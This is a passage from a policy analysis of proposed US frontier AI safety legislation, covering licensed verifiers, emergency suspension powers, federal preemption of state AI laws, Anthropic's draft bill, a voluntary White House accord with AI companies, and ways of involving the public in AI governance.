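The bill makes the verifiers accountable mainly to the Under Secretary, though Freedman describes them as accountable for real-world outcomes. The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if technology has made the verifier's methods obsolete or if a model it passed turns out to be unsafe. A licensed verifier would be liable for a catastrophe only if wilful misconduct were proved by clear and convincing evidence, and only for death or serious physical injury. Few organisations may accept the work without this protection, but it removes an outside check on the Under Secretary's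 judgement.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary would review the rules for safety frameworks every year and the coverage thresholds every two years, but could raise the thresholds and not lower them. The criteria for setting the thresholds include gains in training efficiency, which would usually be a reason to lower them. An Under Secretary who found a dangerous model below the thresholds would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover it.

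In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A first order would last up to 45 days, with a hearing if the company asked for one. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring ten years in prison. Fathom supports the bill but would like the government to have milder tools it could use earlier.

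Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in a statement on Capitol Releases, though he wanted some flaws fixed. OpenAI's Chris Lehane backed parts of the bill in September. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the company had never before supported a federal requirement for outside assessment.

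### The fight over state laws

Most of the opposition concerns preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The July text would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply their general laws.

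The bill would stop states from requiring disclosures about a model's training where they relate to catastrophic risk, and it would not itself make developers disclose their training methods. So if training on written reasoning made a model harder to monitor, no federal rule would require the company to tell the public, and no state could require it either.

The broader June draft would also have limited state rules on how companies build models, for three years. Trahan's office told Saxena that the limit would apply to AB 2013, California's law on training data. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own AI bill had died after the White House opposed it. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said in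 December (quoted in Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His objection applies more strongly to the preemption clause in H.R. 9925, which has no expiry date.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Liz Shuler, president of the labour federation AFL-CIO, also objected, rejecting any attempt to restrict what states can do, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

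The industry argues that 50 sets of rules cost too much. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

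Both sides exaggerate how much state laws on frontier models vary. Developers face less of a patchwork than the industry suggests, because New York and Illinois copied California's tests. The states are also trying fewer approaches than Fiefia's phrase "laboratories of democracy" implies. Their main advantage is that they can act while Congress doesn't. The US Senate seems to have valued that ability in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

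Trahan changed her approach on 19 November 2026. Her new outline proposes "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. That would let states keep updating their rules while Congress was busy with other things. But Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law protects people more. A court would struggle to decide if, for example, a state required companies to publish how far their internal models are ahead of their released ones, while federal law kept that figure confidential to avoid speeding up a race.

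Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and an NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. The House had not voted on the original bill as of early December. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and Trahan would then have to reintroduce it.

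### Anthropic's draft and the White House accord

Anthropic has been circulating a rival AI safety bill. Politico published the draft on 16 October, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises it. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. If an evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the department. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model but could not halt it itself. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

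In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi reports that Bullock thought the draft fairly reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two main respects, its emergency powers and its rulemaking. He called rulemaking very strong in the FRONTIER Act and almost nonexistent in Anthropic's text. Weak rulemaking matters more when a bill also preempts state law, because if no agency can update the federal rule and states can't add to it, every correction has to wait for Congress.

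Bullock also cautioned that a president could use strong powers against a company he disliked. Anthropic has reason to worry about this. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June the federal government made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible protection against abuse, as long as the judge can act quickly. But the need for that protection does not explain why an agency should have so little power to update technical definitions.

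thezvi accused Anthropic of putting its business interests ahead of safety. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, replied that preemption should be narrow and should come only with a very strong national standard. He promised to revise the wording so that states kept an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. In September 2025 the company had backed SB 53 on the ground that AI would not "wait for consensus in Washington", as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported. That argument counts against preemption whenever Congress is likely to be slow to update its own law.

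The quickest new commitments of 2026 came from outside Congress, in a voluntary accord signed on 29 September by President Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

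The companies could revise those standards at any meeting, so the accord could keep up with almost any change in training. But it has no penalties, and it leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other." Rivals have some reason to watch one another, but they also share an interest in standards that all of them can meet, and voters have no way to change what they agree.

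### Who decides for the public

All of these arrangements leave the details to specialists, so legislators need advisers who don't work for the companies. Congress used to get such advice from the Office of Technology Assessment, which it set up in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995. The office was respected, but critics complained that its studies often took too long to influence a vote. In November 2026 more than two dozen House members formed a caucus whose work will include responding to AI incidents. Lau and colleagues report that it will rely on members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence agencies. Contacts can respond quickly, but Congress would be in a stronger position with some experts on its own staff.

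Ordinary citizens can handle questions about AI if given time and evidence. In 2019 researchers in England ran two citizens' juries, of 18 people each, on whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or should be able to explain its decisions. The jurors mostly preferred accuracy in medicine, for example in diagnosing strokes, but gave explanations more weight in hiring and criminal justice. This distinction was more useful than the experts' debate, which had tended to be about explanation in general. However, neither the jurors nor the organisers could make anyone adopt the juries' conclusions.

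Anthropic came closer to letting the public shape a training method in 2023, when it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. Anthropic turned the popular ones into a set of principles, about half of which overlapped with its own, and trained a small model on them. In tests, the model was about as capable as one trained on the company's principles and showed less social bias. This shows that a developer can use public views directly in training at modest cost. But the public was consulted rather than given control, because Anthropic chose the question, interpreted the answers and decided what to do with the result.

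Some people hope to make public participation as fast as AI development. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving each citizen a software agent that would learn the citizen's views and vote on legislation for them. Millions of these agents could vote on a change to a compute threshold overnight. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a more modest system, described in *Science* in 2024, that reads the opinions of a small group, drafts a statement the members might all accept, and revises it after they criticise it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

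The two proposals differ in what they leave to people. In the DeepMind experiments, participants read each statement and could reject it. An agent that votes overnight relies on a prediction of what its owner would say, but people often change their minds when they hear an argument. The Cambridge review board on recombinant DNA reached its unanimous view only after about 100 hours of testimony and deliberation. Software that polled the members on the first day would have been much faster, but it would have recorded views they did not yet have good reasons for.

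A citizen who loses a vote must also be able to ask for the reasons and campaign to reverse the result. That takes time, and the result becomes very hard to reverse if the next thousand decisions already depend on it. The agents would probably run on models from the same companies the rules were supposed to govern, and citizens could not know what those companies had rewarded in training.
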